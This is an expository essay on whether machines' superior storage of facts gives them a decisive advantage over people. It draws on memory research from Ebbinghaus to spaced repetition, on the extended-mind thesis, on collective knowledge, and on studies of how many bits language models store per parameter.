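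Shereshevsky's memory may also have been less automatic than it is in the legend. In a New Yorker article quoted in the forum post *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, a nephew recalled that Shereshevsky could be forgetful when he didn't try to memorise something, and that he trained for hours a day for his stage performances. Luria also records strengths that retellings tend to leave out. When Shereshevsky could picture all the elements of a problem, he solved it faster than people with normal memories, and he often caught contradictions in stories that their writers had missed.

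People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date. The systematic review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* found that their intelligence was generally in the normal range. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, note that memories do not continually flood them. If remembering a great deal were enough to damage a person's thinking, we would expect to see the damage in these people. But their exceptional memory is for the events of their own lives, and in several studies they did no better than average at repeating strings of digits, so they provide little evidence about someone who remembers 10,000 dates.

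### Keeping the records somewhere else

Defenders of machine memory can accept most of this and reply that a machine can keep exact records in a file and use a separate system alongside them to generalise. If the fly could have recorded that the first smell came with a shock, and until when, it could have kept the old lesson and still learned the new one. Richards and Frankland partly concede the point, citing neural networks with external memory as a challenge to the view that a network must trade off keeping old memories against learning new ones.

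Karpathy's proposal is a version of this reply, since his cognitive core would still have access to the facts. He would only move them out of the weights, which he describes as a "hazy recollection" of the training text, to a place where the model can consult them. He observed that a model gives much better answers about a book when it has the full chapter in its context window. Patel worked out that one model, Llama 3, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes per token in its context window, some 35 million times as much. (Like Hinton's figures, this compares the size of the storage, which is a poor guide to how much the model knows.)

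The reply is largely right about interference, but retrieval can still fail, and a system that generalises badly will also be bad at judging which records apply. If the file holds an old and a new meaning for a Hungarian word, dating them helps only if the reader can tell which meaning the sentence needs. A model also needs some knowledge before it can search at all, which is one reason for Karpathy's basic curriculum.

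None of these writers denies the storage claim, and Karpathy complains that machines memorise too well. They also dispute little of the usefulness claim. Chollet accepts that stored answers and extra training data produce real skill, and only Karpathy suggests that facts in the weights might make a model worse at some tasks.

They dispute the part of the decisive-advantage claim that rests on memory. If intelligence is the ability to deal with what is new, a machine can't surpass people in it just by holding more facts. Their argument is weaker against the part that rests on copying because, as Scott said, copies of a system that learns can go on learning.

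The defenders' reply also applies to people, who have long kept exact records outside their heads. Shereshevsky wrote down what he wanted to forget, and when that failed he burned the paper, but he still remembered. Most people easily forget a phone number they have written down, and they can still look it up when they need it.

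## The case that people with books and search engines share most of the benefit

A Hungarian learner can almost always consult a dictionary on her phone, a grammar book, or a teacher. A laptop with a vocabulary file easily beats her unaided memory, but if her phone gives her the word *könyvtár* within a few seconds, the laptop is only a few seconds ahead. On this view, machines store facts better than people do, but people get most of the benefit because the facts are stored for their use.

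### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a record outside the head can count as part of a person's memory. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too.

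Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even with everything inside his head unchanged.

They don't think that every record counts. They list four features of Otto's case:

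- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he accepts what he reads there automatically;
- he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last of these is necessary. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them, and trusting. Smartphones have since made it much easier to consult the Internet constantly, but a sensible person still doesn't automatically believe whatever a search returns.

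The learner's vocabulary notebook could have all four features. A dictionary she downloaded this morning lacks the last one, since she has never seen most of its entries. So the outside memory that most clearly counts as hers is one she has to build entry by entry, which takes far longer than copying a file.

An obvious objection is that Inga can recall a fact faster than Otto can look it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply with a third character, Lucy, whose brain has only a slow connection between her memory and the rest of her thinking. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, although she thinks less efficiently. This is a good reply about what Lucy believes, but the argument about machines concerns what a mind can do with its facts, and a slow connection can make a large difference to that.

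### Remembering where to look

In 2011, the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on whether people treat computers as an outside memory. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) describes the first. Students got 98% of 16 easy questions right and 47% of 16 hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each set of questions, they saw words in blue or red and pressed a key to indicate the colour. People tend to be slower at this when the word relates to something already on their minds. Words such as "Google" slowed the students more after the hard questions, and the researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the Internet.

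The other experiments tested memory. The students read trivia, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. According to The Hechinger Report, those who thought the computer had saved the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected to have no access. But people who expected access were better at remembering where to find the information.

The British Psychological Society pointed out that none of this involved the Internet, and that students might have done the same with notebooks or friends. That is a fair criticism of headlines about Google changing our brains, but it is consistent with the view that people have always kept part of their memory outside their own heads.

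The colour experiment has not held up. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), repeated it with 234 people and did not find the effect. Sparrow objected to details of the design, such as having participants hold one number in mind for a whole block of words, when the original study gave them a new six-digit number for each word. Hesselmann restored the original procedure and replaced outdated computer words. After hard questions, the 89 people whose results he analysed took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. His data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

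The 2018 project retested only the first experiment with a positive result from each paper, so it did not retest the memory experiments. Other researchers did, and some reported at a conference that year that they could not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, offer a likely reason. In their experiments, people remembered saved statements less well only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked reliably, which makes sense because people have little reason to rely on storage that might fail.

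Later experiments used actual searches. The Hechinger Report describes five, published in 2021 as *Information without knowledge*, in which some participants had to find a web page through Google while others received its text. The searchers found and read the right page but scored lower on a quiz about it. They were at least as confident as the others that they had learned the material.

An outside store therefore partly replaces a person's memory instead of simply adding to it. One explanation, which Kelly and Risko tested in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, is that people make less effort to learn what they expect to be able to look up. This is sensible if the store is there when they need it. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026), a review of many experiments, found that outside aids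 make people's results on memory tasks more alike. Another such review, Gong and Yang's *Google effects on memory* (2024), found that people who already know a lot are less affected by relying on the Internet.

### Knowledge held by groups

Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can serve the same purpose as the notebook. For example, a regular customer might rely on his waiter to remember his favourite meals, and many people rely on an accountant in much the same way.

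The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success rests on knowledge that groups accumulate and pass on. *Animal and human innovation* summarises a strong version of this argument, which he developed with Michael Muthukrishna. They claim that living together and learning from one another made people inventive, and they reject the idea that inventions come from unusually gifted individuals or require an understanding of why something works.

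*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains how this could happen. People usually understand only part of how the things around them work and overestimate how much they understand. But they can copy whatever seems to work best and make small improvements, so good solutions accumulate even if no one could have designed them from scratch. Larger advances tend to come from luck and from combining existing ideas. A group needs enough members to keep this knowledge in use. Camerer and colleagues cite an experiment by Derex and colleagues (2013) with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people, in which larger groups were more likely to keep both of two tasks going.

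If Henrich is right, it is misleading to compare a chatbot's knowledge with one person's, as Hinton does when he says that chatbots know thousands of times more. Hardly anyone could build a car alone, but car companies build millions. To surpass people in practice, machines would have to do better than whole organisations, with their specialists and records.

But machines can read most of what groups have written down, and a single model can hold knowledge that a company has to spread over a hundred departments. Machines can also form groups themselves. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that help a group to innovate: how connected its members are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas and practices are. Copies of a model could do extremely well on connection and accuracy, but identical copies would do badly on variety. A thousand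 of them may combine ideas no better than one copy with more time.

### Lee's many specialised machines

The journalist Timothy B. Lee also thinks that knowledge matters a great deal, and he concludes from this that no single machine will dominate. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023, he argues that a chess program keeps improving with better algorithms and more computing power because it has the whole board and all the rules. Translating a document or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on algorithms and computing power.

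Lee imagined a physics student who reaches the limits of what physicists know after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat the first 20. He suspected that AI systems would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. To go further, they would need experiments, which are slow and require people's help. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb.

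A company can use the same computing power for any purpose, but most knowledge is useful only in its own field. Knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, so Lee expects the best AI for designing them to come from those companies or their partners. He expects the same in other industries. He compares people who fear a single all-powerful AI to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945. Hayek argued that planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people.

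Lee's weak step is to infer specialised machines from specialised knowledge. People specialise largely because learning a second field takes years. That reason does not apply to a machine that can easily store facts about both rockets and French literature. Lee's better reason is that companies keep much of their knowledge private, but this would keep machines specialised only as long as companies did not give the same general model access to their files.

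Lee's point about experiments is stronger, though Nick Bostrom gave him a partial answer in an interview. He suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system could choose designs that don't depend on precise measurements, much as Lego bricks click into place without being measured. A reader who commented on the article noted that AlphaZero, a chess program, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, so a machine can sometimes produce knowledge that no one gave it. This works much better for chess and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, than for developing light bulbs.

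Even if Lee is right about all of this, machines could still surpass people one field at a time. He accepts that AI systems may eventually be better than people at almost every cognitive task. He argues against one system surpassing people at everything so quickly that it takes over the world, but the decisive-advantage claim doesn't require that.

If much valuable knowledge is locked up in people's brains, as he remarks, the learner cannot find it on her phone either. Scott's chess grandmaster could not write down how he plays, and neither a library nor a machine that has only read the library can supply what he left out. A colleague can sometimes show her what no book explains, which is a reason to count colleagues among a person's resources. What people have not written down also limits what machines can gain from reading.

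### What a lookup costs

Looking up a fact takes seconds, while recalling a familiar one usually takes a fraction of a second. The delay hardly matters for a single fact, and sometimes an outside tool is faster than the mind. Clark and Chalmers cite calculations that a Tetris player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in her head, but about 300 to choose the button and rotate the shape on the screen.

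The delay matters much more when a problem needs many facts at once. Suppose a historian has 200 statements from old letters about where people were on particular days, and she wants to find every pair that cannot both be true. There are 200 × 199 / 2, or 19,900, pairs. Suppose also that it takes her 10 seconds to look up a statement in a database, one second to find it on a printed sheet, and half a second to recall it. If each statement is five chunks long, Simon's figure of eight seconds per chunk gives 40 seconds to memorise it. Ignoring forgetting and the time she needs to think about each pair, she would take roughly this long:

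| Method | Preparation | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one statement in mind and look up the other, for every pair | none | 55 hours | 55 hours |
| Print all the statements, then compare every pair | 33 minutes | 5.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Memorise all the statements, then compare every pair | 2.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 5 hours |
| Print the statements in order of name and date, then compare neighbours | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 37 minutes |

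Recall is twenty times as fast as a fresh lookup, but once we include the time spent memorising the statements, it saves only about an hour compared with a printed sheet. It would save more if she needed the same statements again next month. Sorting the statements beats the other methods. A computer program could make all 19,900 comparisons in well under a second if she gave it a simple rule, such as "same person, same day, different cities".

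But sorting and simple rules only find the kind of conflict the historian already has in mind. If one letter puts Mr Kovács in Vienna on 3 May and another puts him in Budapest, the sorted sheet shows the two statements next to each other. Suppose another letter mentions that floods closed a bridge for the first week of May, and another says Mrs Szabó drove across it on the 4th. These statements are far apart on the sheet, and the historian has no reason to search for the bridge. If she had memorised both, reading about the floods might have reminded her of Mrs Szabó's drive.

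Defenders of memorising facts in schools make a similar point. In a Taipei Times column, Chris Bryant quotes the American educator E. D. Hirsch, who wrote in 2000 that "it takes knowledge to gain knowledge". He also quotes the British politician Nick Gibb, who said that being able to "just Google it" depends heavily on what a person already has in long-term memory. Someone who has never heard of a fact may not think to search for it.

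A language model with all 200 statements in its context window might detect the problem with the bridge. The historian can get the same help if she has such a model on her phone, but then the comparison is between a person with a machine and the same machine alone. She does better only if she can add something to its work, such as knowing that the man who wrote about the floods often got his dates wrong.

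## How much it costs a person to learn a list, and why

The historian's two hours of memorising don't include the time needed to counter forgetting. If she learns 200 statements on Monday, she will have forgotten many of them by Friday, and over the years she may spend much more time keeping them in memory than she spent learning them.

### The forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, made the first rigorous measurements of forgetting in 1879 and 1880, using himself as the only subject. He tried memorising tones, digits and verses from Byron's *Don Juan*, but the verses varied too much in the meanings they called up. So he invented nonsense syllables, which were about equally unfamiliar.

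Ebbinghaus read a row of 13 syllables aloud at a fixed speed until he could recite it, then went on to the next row. After a delay he learned the same rows again. He measured what he had retained by his savings, the share of the original effort that he did not have to repeat:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list takes 25 minutes to learn and 20 minutes to relearn a day later, the savings are 5/25, or 20%.

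Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning lists of 104 syllables. The paper compares his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication:

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
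| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus had lost more than half his savings within an hour, but between the first day and the thirty-first he lost only another 13 percentage points. The other three curves look much the same, except for Dros's last figure. That figure is based on repetitions; measured in seconds, he saved 9%. He had also learned all his 31-day lists near the start, when he was learning faster. Murre and Dros calculate that correcting for this would raise his savings to about 14%, which is still below the others.

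Ebbinghaus fitted a formula to his results, with *t* in minutes and logarithms to base 10:

savings = 1.84 / ((log *t*)^1.25 + 1.84)

The formula gives 30% after one day, when he measured 34%, and 21% after 31 days, which matches his measurement. It gives 17% after a year, but he never tested that interval, and he warned that the formula was only shorthand for one person's results.

Savings can also overstate how much a person can recall. Ebbinghaus always read a row again before he tried to recite it, so savings can reflect memories too weak for him to produce unaided. Murre and Dros imagine someone who learns any row in one attempt and has completely forgotten it ten minutes later. He would score perfect savings every time, because relearning would never take more than one attempt either. Similarly, a Hungarian learner with savings of 21% may be unable to recall a single word. One advantage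 of savings is that they don't depend on how strongly the person first learned the material, as Murre and Chessa (2022) proved mathematically in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure of memory performance*.

### How long a new item takes

Simon calculated from Ebbinghaus's records that Ebbinghaus needed ten to twelve seconds to learn each syllable. Dros needed 17 to 18 seconds, or about half an hour for a list. American college students in experiments in the 1930s needed ten to fifteen seconds. Showing the students a new syllable every two seconds instead of every four hardly changed the total time, because they needed about twice as many passes through the list.

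Learning time depended much more on how meaningful the material was to the learner. People learned unrelated one-syllable words in about a third of the time they needed for the least meaningful syllables, and Ebbinghaus learned *Don Juan* in about a tenth of the time per syllable that he needed for nonsense syllables. Even grouping the items helps. In an experiment that Simon describes, McLean and Gregg gave people 24 letters in scrambled order. Those who saw several letters on each card learned the list in about half the time of those who saw one per card.

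Simon explained these differences by the number of chunks a person has to learn. Familiar material comes in fewer chunks, and he estimated that each chunk takes eight seconds to learn. The estimate is rough, and Simon claimed only that the figure was constant to within a factor of about two. At exactly eight seconds per chunk, "QUV", which has three chunks, would take 24 seconds, twice as long as Ebbinghaus needed for a syllable.

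If a typical Hungarian word consists of three unfamiliar chunks, it takes 24 seconds to learn, so 5,000 words take about 33 hours. At an hour a day, a learner who forgot nothing could finish the list in five weeks.

### Making pictures

People can speed up the first stage with the keyword method. The learner links the foreign word to an English word that sounds like part of it, then pictures that keyword together with the meaning. The Russian word *zvonok*, for example, means "bell" and ends with a sound like "oak", so a student might picture an oak with little brass bells for acorns. Atkinson and Raugh (1975) tested the method on 52 Stanford undergraduates who had never studied Russian, in *An Application of the Mnemonic Keyword Method to the Acquisition of a Russian Vocabulary*.

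The students studied 120 nouns, 40 a day for three days. Each day they went through that day's words three times, with ten seconds per word, and took a test after each round. One group saw a keyword beside every translation, while the other studied however they liked. The day after the last session, the keyword group could translate 72% of the words and the other group 46%. In a surprise test about six weeks after the experiment began, the keyword group translated 43% and the other group 28%.

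Both groups therefore lost about two-fifths of what they had known. The pictures made learning faster but apparently did nothing to slow forgetting. Both groups studied each word for 30 seconds. Not counting the tests, that comes to about 70 seconds of study time for each word the keyword group still knew after six weeks, and about 107 seconds for the other group.

A committee of four had chosen the keywords, and students in a similar experiment did somewhat worse when they had to invent their own. The test also went only from Russian to English. Someone who starts from "bell" and remembers the oak still has to come up with the rest of *zvonok*. *A Mnemonic Method for the Acquisition of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Raugh and Atkinson, 1974), by the same researchers, reports a larger difference for Spanish in one experiment, 88% against 28%. According to Mempowered, a website about memory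 techniques, later studies have tended to find smaller effects.

Memory athletes take the use of pictures much further. In the historic-dates event at memory championships, competitors have five minutes to memorise a list of made-up events with their years, and then 20 minutes to match the years to the events. Competitors usually prepare by learning a code that turns numbers into pictures. In one common code, 1 stands for *t* or *d*, 7 for *k*, 4 for *r* and 3 for *m*, so 17 can be a duck and 43 a ram. If the list says that penguins opened a bank in 1743, the competitor imagines a duck riding a ram into a bank full of penguins. Later, the penguins remind her of the duck and the ram, which she decodes as 1743.

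Sources differ on the world record for memorising dates. Guinness World Records' *Most historical dates recalled in five minutes* lists Syeda Kisa Zehra, who memorised 241 in Karachi in December 2020. IAM Stats' *5-minute Dates* lists Prateek Yadav, with 148 in October 2019. According to Art of Memory's *World Memory Championships*, the sport split in 2016 after a dispute between players and the World Memory Sports Council, and the new International Association of Memory (IAM) runs its own championships. The split explains why there are two records, but it doesn't account for the 63% gap between them.

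Even memorizing 148 dates in five minutes takes only about two seconds per date, well below eight seconds per chunk. Simon allows for this speed because experts who have built a suitable structure in long-term memory, such as a fixed picture for every number, can add new information to it in a second or two. They also concentrate unusually well. In one test described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Memory*, people had to judge whether sums were right while remembering a digit from each. Memory athletes got six or seven of the seven series right, and the comparison group got two.

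A memory athlete who memorised one date every two seconds would get through 5,000 dates in less than three hours, if she could keep up that pace. A five-minute event doesn't show whether she could, and it requires her to remember the dates for only about 25 minutes.

### Keeping 5,000 words for twenty years

To remember the words for decades, the learner has to review them. The most efficient known method is spaced repetition, which means reviewing each word soon after learning it and then less and less often. Psychologists have long known that this works better than cramming. Gwern Branwen's *Spaced Repetition for Efficient Learning* describes the biological reason as an open question.

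In a 2018 essay on Anki, a flashcard program that schedules reviews in this way, the researcher Michael Nielsen estimated how much time each fact takes. Each correct answer makes the next interval about 2.4 times as long, so the intervals run to roughly 1, 2.4, 6, 14, 33 and 80 days, and eventually to years. When he gets a card wrong, its intervals start over. A review takes him about eight seconds.

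The total time depends on how often he forgets. If he fails a card once every four years, he will fail it five times in 20 years, with about ten reviews each time. Those 50 reviews take about seven minutes. If he fails it only once every seven years, he needs about 33 reviews, which take a little over four minutes. Reviewing the card every week for 20 years would take more than two hours.

Nielsen had used Anki for only two and a half years, so he was extrapolating a long way from the habits of one enthusiastic user. He had chosen most of his roughly 10,000 cards because he cared about the subject, and he found it harder to engage with cards he no longer had a use for. A person learning a list someone else chose may do worse. But he also thought the program was too strict in sending a failed card back to the start, and that with a better schedule two minutes might be enough.

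At *t* minutes per word, 5,000 words take 5,000 × *t* / 60 hours:

| Method | Minutes per word | Hours for 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's hoped-for schedule | 2 | 167 |
| Nielsen's lower estimate | 4 | 333 |
| Nielsen's higher estimate | 7 | 583 |
| Weekly flashcards for 20 years | 139 | 11,556 |

Suppose each pair takes up 40 bytes in the file, which is more than the 20 characters assumed earlier. The whole list is then 200 kilobytes, and a computer that copies a gigabyte per second can copy it in 0.2 milliseconds. A person who takes four minutes to learn each word needs six billion times as long.

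The comparison is slightly uneven because the learner's 333 hours cover 20 years of remembering, while the copying time covers only the initial copy. Keeping the file for 20 years means occasionally copying it to a new disk, but that hardly changes the ratio between the two times. If the learner's friend wants to know the words too, he needs another 333 hours.

On Simon's figures, fixing every word in memory once took only 33 hours, so perhaps nine-tenths of the time goes to keeping the words. The learner can spread that work out, which makes it more manageable. Over 20 years, 333 hours averages less than three minutes a day, though each word needs its reviews closer together just after she has learned or forgotten it. Nielsen kept up with all his cards in 15 to 20 minutes a day. Roger Craig, who set several records on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2010 and 2011, had prepared partly with Anki.

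### What people keep without reviewing

Some knowledge lasts for decades with almost no review. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years before. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then stayed level for up to 30 years before declining again.

Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted "permastore". His analysis suggested that each piece of knowledge either disappeared within six years or lasted more than 25. People who had taken more Spanish and earned better grades kept more. He compared different people at different times after their schooling, so his curves depend on statistical adjustments for how much each person had once known.

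This helps someone who studies Hungarian for years, because she can stop practicing much of it, but it is less help to someone who learns a list. Bahrick and Phelps (1987) tested 35 people eight years after they had learned and relearned 50 pairs of English and Spanish words. The chance that they could still recall a word ranged from 0% to 23%, depending on how they had learned it. It was highest for words that they had picked up after one or two presentations and then relearned at intervals of 30 days.

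### Why it is so slow

Part of the delay comes from telling new items apart. Simon and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum built EPAM, a computer model of how people memorise, which sorts each item through a branching series of tests. To store an unfamiliar item, EPAM has to grow new branches that separate it from everything similar. Simon thought people spent the eight seconds growing these branches, and that they could add a detail to an existing branch much faster. A beginner in Hungarian has to grow new branches for nearly every word.

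The next difficulty is interference. Dros became slower as his experiment went on. A new list took him on average 2.67 seconds longer each day, an increase of about 200 seconds over 75 days, or 11% of the time he needed for a list. Murre and Dros suggest that the earlier lists may have interfered with the later ones, though he may also just have been tired. By the end he had learned about a hundred lists of syllables that all sounded alike. Hungarian words are more varied, but a learner who knows *könyvtár* and then meets *könyvesbolt* may well confuse them, because both are long, begin the same way and have related meanings.

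Facts about a single subject can also interfere with one another when a person tries to recall them. In 1974, the psychologist John Anderson had people memorise sentences such as "the hippie is in the park", in which some characters appeared in one place and others in two or three. He then showed them sentences and asked whether each was one they had learned. The more places a character had been in, and the more characters a place had held, the longer people took to answer. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because the facts fan out from the idea they share.

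The effect was small, about a tenth of a second between the easiest and hardest sentences. Experts aren't the slowest people to answer a question about their own subject, though they would be if the effect applied in full to everything we know. An experiment by Smith, Adams and Schorr in 1978 suggests why. Extra facts about a person slowed participants down much less when the facts all belonged to one familiar story, such as launching a ship. A learner has no such story to rely on when memorizing a list of unrelated dates about one king.

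One explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. They argued that no single learning system can store both new experiences and general knowledge well, so the brain needs two. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them separate. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores general knowledge in connections that many memories share, so it has to change those connections slowly.

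They showed the problem with a small neural network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can fly and salmon can swim. Then they taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals, because the training changed connections it also used for them. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, but it forgot little. On their theory, the hippocampus stores the new memory and replays it many times among older ones, during sleep and at other times, while the cortex gradually learns it.

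The best-known support for the theory comes from people with damage to the hippocampus. They have great difficulty forming lasting memories of new facts and events, yet they often remember things from many years before the injury. Results from Ebbinghaus's method may also hint at it. Both Dros and Mack had higher savings after one day than after nine hours. Murre and Dros concluded that the curve probably jumps at 24 hours, and some researchers attribute the jump to sleep. The effect is small and comes from very few subjects, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

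The cortex can learn faster than the original theory suggested. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and their colleagues trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places in an arena. After that, the rats could learn a new flavour and its place in a single trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it. In 2013 McClelland reported that his kind of network could also learn a new fact quickly if it fitted what the network had already learned. The penguin had been an especially hard case because it contradicted what the network had learned about birds.

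The theory gives a reason why an arbitrary list needs so many reviews, but not why learning a chunk takes eight seconds. A file avoids this problem because adding a word doesn't change the earlier ones, but a neural network that learns the same 5,000 words in its weights doesn't avoid it automatically.

### Where people do much better

A list of arbitrary pairs is close to the worst case for human memory, and people do far better at some other tasks, such as recognizing pictures. In 1973 Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each over several days. He then showed them two pictures at a time, one old and one new, and asked which they had seen before. They chose correctly about 83% of the time.

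Some of those answers were guesses. If someone remembers a share *p* of the pictures and guesses on the rest, she will get *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 of the pairs right. Setting this equal to 0.83 gives *p* = 0.66, or 6,600 pictures, after about 14 hours of looking. As in Shepard's experiment with photographs, the viewers may have needed only a few cues from each picture. But in 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects and then asked which of two versions of the same object they had seen. People chose correctly nearly nine times out of ten, even when the versions differed only in a detail such as whether a door was open.

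All of this is recognition, which is much of what a learner needs to read Hungarian, but she needs recall to speak it.

People also learn many words without studying them. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in 2016 that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 English words, counting *walk* and *walked* as one. That is about eight times the Hungarian learner's 5,000 words, and it averages nearly six new words a day from birth. Only a small share of the 42,000 can have come from vocabulary lists.

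Picking up words through reading still takes time. In the 1980s, William Nagy and his colleagues estimated that a schoolchild who meets an unknown word once in ordinary reading has about one chance in twenty of learning it. At that rate she has to meet it about 20 times on average, which takes a lot of reading. She also enjoys the story or learns about volcanoes while she reads, so only part of that time should count as time spent learning vocabulary.

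Connected material also lasts better than nonsense. *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column from the American Federation of Teachers, describes research on how well students remembered a course. After three months they recognised its concepts and important names with 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 65% over three years and hardly fell after that. These results come from recognition tests, so we can't compare them directly with Ebbinghaus's savings, but the students had kept a good deal without relearning the course.

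### How many bits a person remembers

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much a person remembers in total. From experiments on reading, pictures and other material, he calculated that people usually retained about two bits of information for each second of study. He concluded that an adult has roughly a billion bits in long-term memory, or about 125 megabytes. Two bits a second for 16 hours a day over 70 years would come to nearly three billion bits, but people forget some of what they learn and don't spend every waking hour learning.

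Landauer's rate agrees reasonably well with Simon's. Suppose an unfamiliar Hungarian word consists of three chunks and contains about 30 bits of new information, allowing for letter combinations that are easy to guess. Learning it would take 15 seconds at Landauer's two bits a second and 24 seconds at Simon's eight seconds a chunk.

Later estimates vary enormously because they measure different things. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult's knowledge of English takes up about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, mostly for the meanings of words. That is about 1% of Landauer's total, which seems plausible, since people know much besides their language. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined connections between neurons in a rat's hippocampus and found about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each connection to store 4.7 bits. If the human brain has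 a hundred trillion connections and each can hold that much, its capacity is around 470 trillion bits, almost half a million times Landauer's total.

The last number estimates how much the brain could hold, not how much a person knows. It also assumes that rat and human connections are alike, and that the brain can use every connection independently. Landauer's estimate is more relevant here because he started from what people could remember, although he had to extrapolate from short experiments to a whole life. If his estimate is right to within a factor of ten, a person has plenty of room for 5,000 words. Learning them is hard because she can store only a few bits at a time, and she will forget much of what she learns within days unless she reviews it.

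## How well language models hold facts in their weights

A laptop can copy the Hungarian vocabulary list in a fraction of a millisecond, but a language model running on the same laptop has to learn the list by repetition, as a person does, and may still get some of it wrong.

### How training stores a fact

The training program raises or lowers each weight, depending on which would have made the right next word more probable. Suppose *könyvtár* starts with a probability of 1 in 50,000 after the words "The Hungarian for *library* is". When the line comes up again, the probability may be 1 in 20,000, and after enough repetitions it is close to 1.

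Between appearances of a fact in the training text, most of the text is about other things and pushes the same weights in other directions. In 2024 Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model gave them. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. People forget facts in a similar way between reviews.

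The change in probability also shows how much the model has stored:

bits stored = log₂(probability after training / probability before)

If the probability a model assigns to *könyvtár* rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2, the model has stored log₂(25,000), or about 14.6 bits. One more bit would raise the probability to 1.

### How many facts fit in a model

Ordinary text is a poor test of capacity because nobody can say exactly how many facts it contains. So Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name and picked a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so the models had to store these values because they couldn't work them out. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and an employer was one of 263, or about 8 bits. With one more bit for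 the pronoun, the attributes came to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

The models resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between one million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, they could store about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of size or shape, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with slightly more capacity than the facts required learned nearly all of them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they thought was more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

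A year later, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small models on strings of 64 symbols, each chosen at random from 2,048, so each symbol carried 11 bits and each string 704. As they gave a model more strings, the amount it stored rose to a clear limit. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings.

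Neither paper tests why the figures differ, but there are two likely reasons. First, Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and facts, although their models also had to learn the surrounding English sentences and how to retrieve each fact from a person's name. Morris and colleagues counted every symbol in their random strings. Second, Morris and colleagues trained their models for much longer. The models saw about two billion strings in total, so in a set of 36,000 different strings, each would have appeared more than 50,000 times. The 2-bit figure is the better guide for someone who wants answers to questions.

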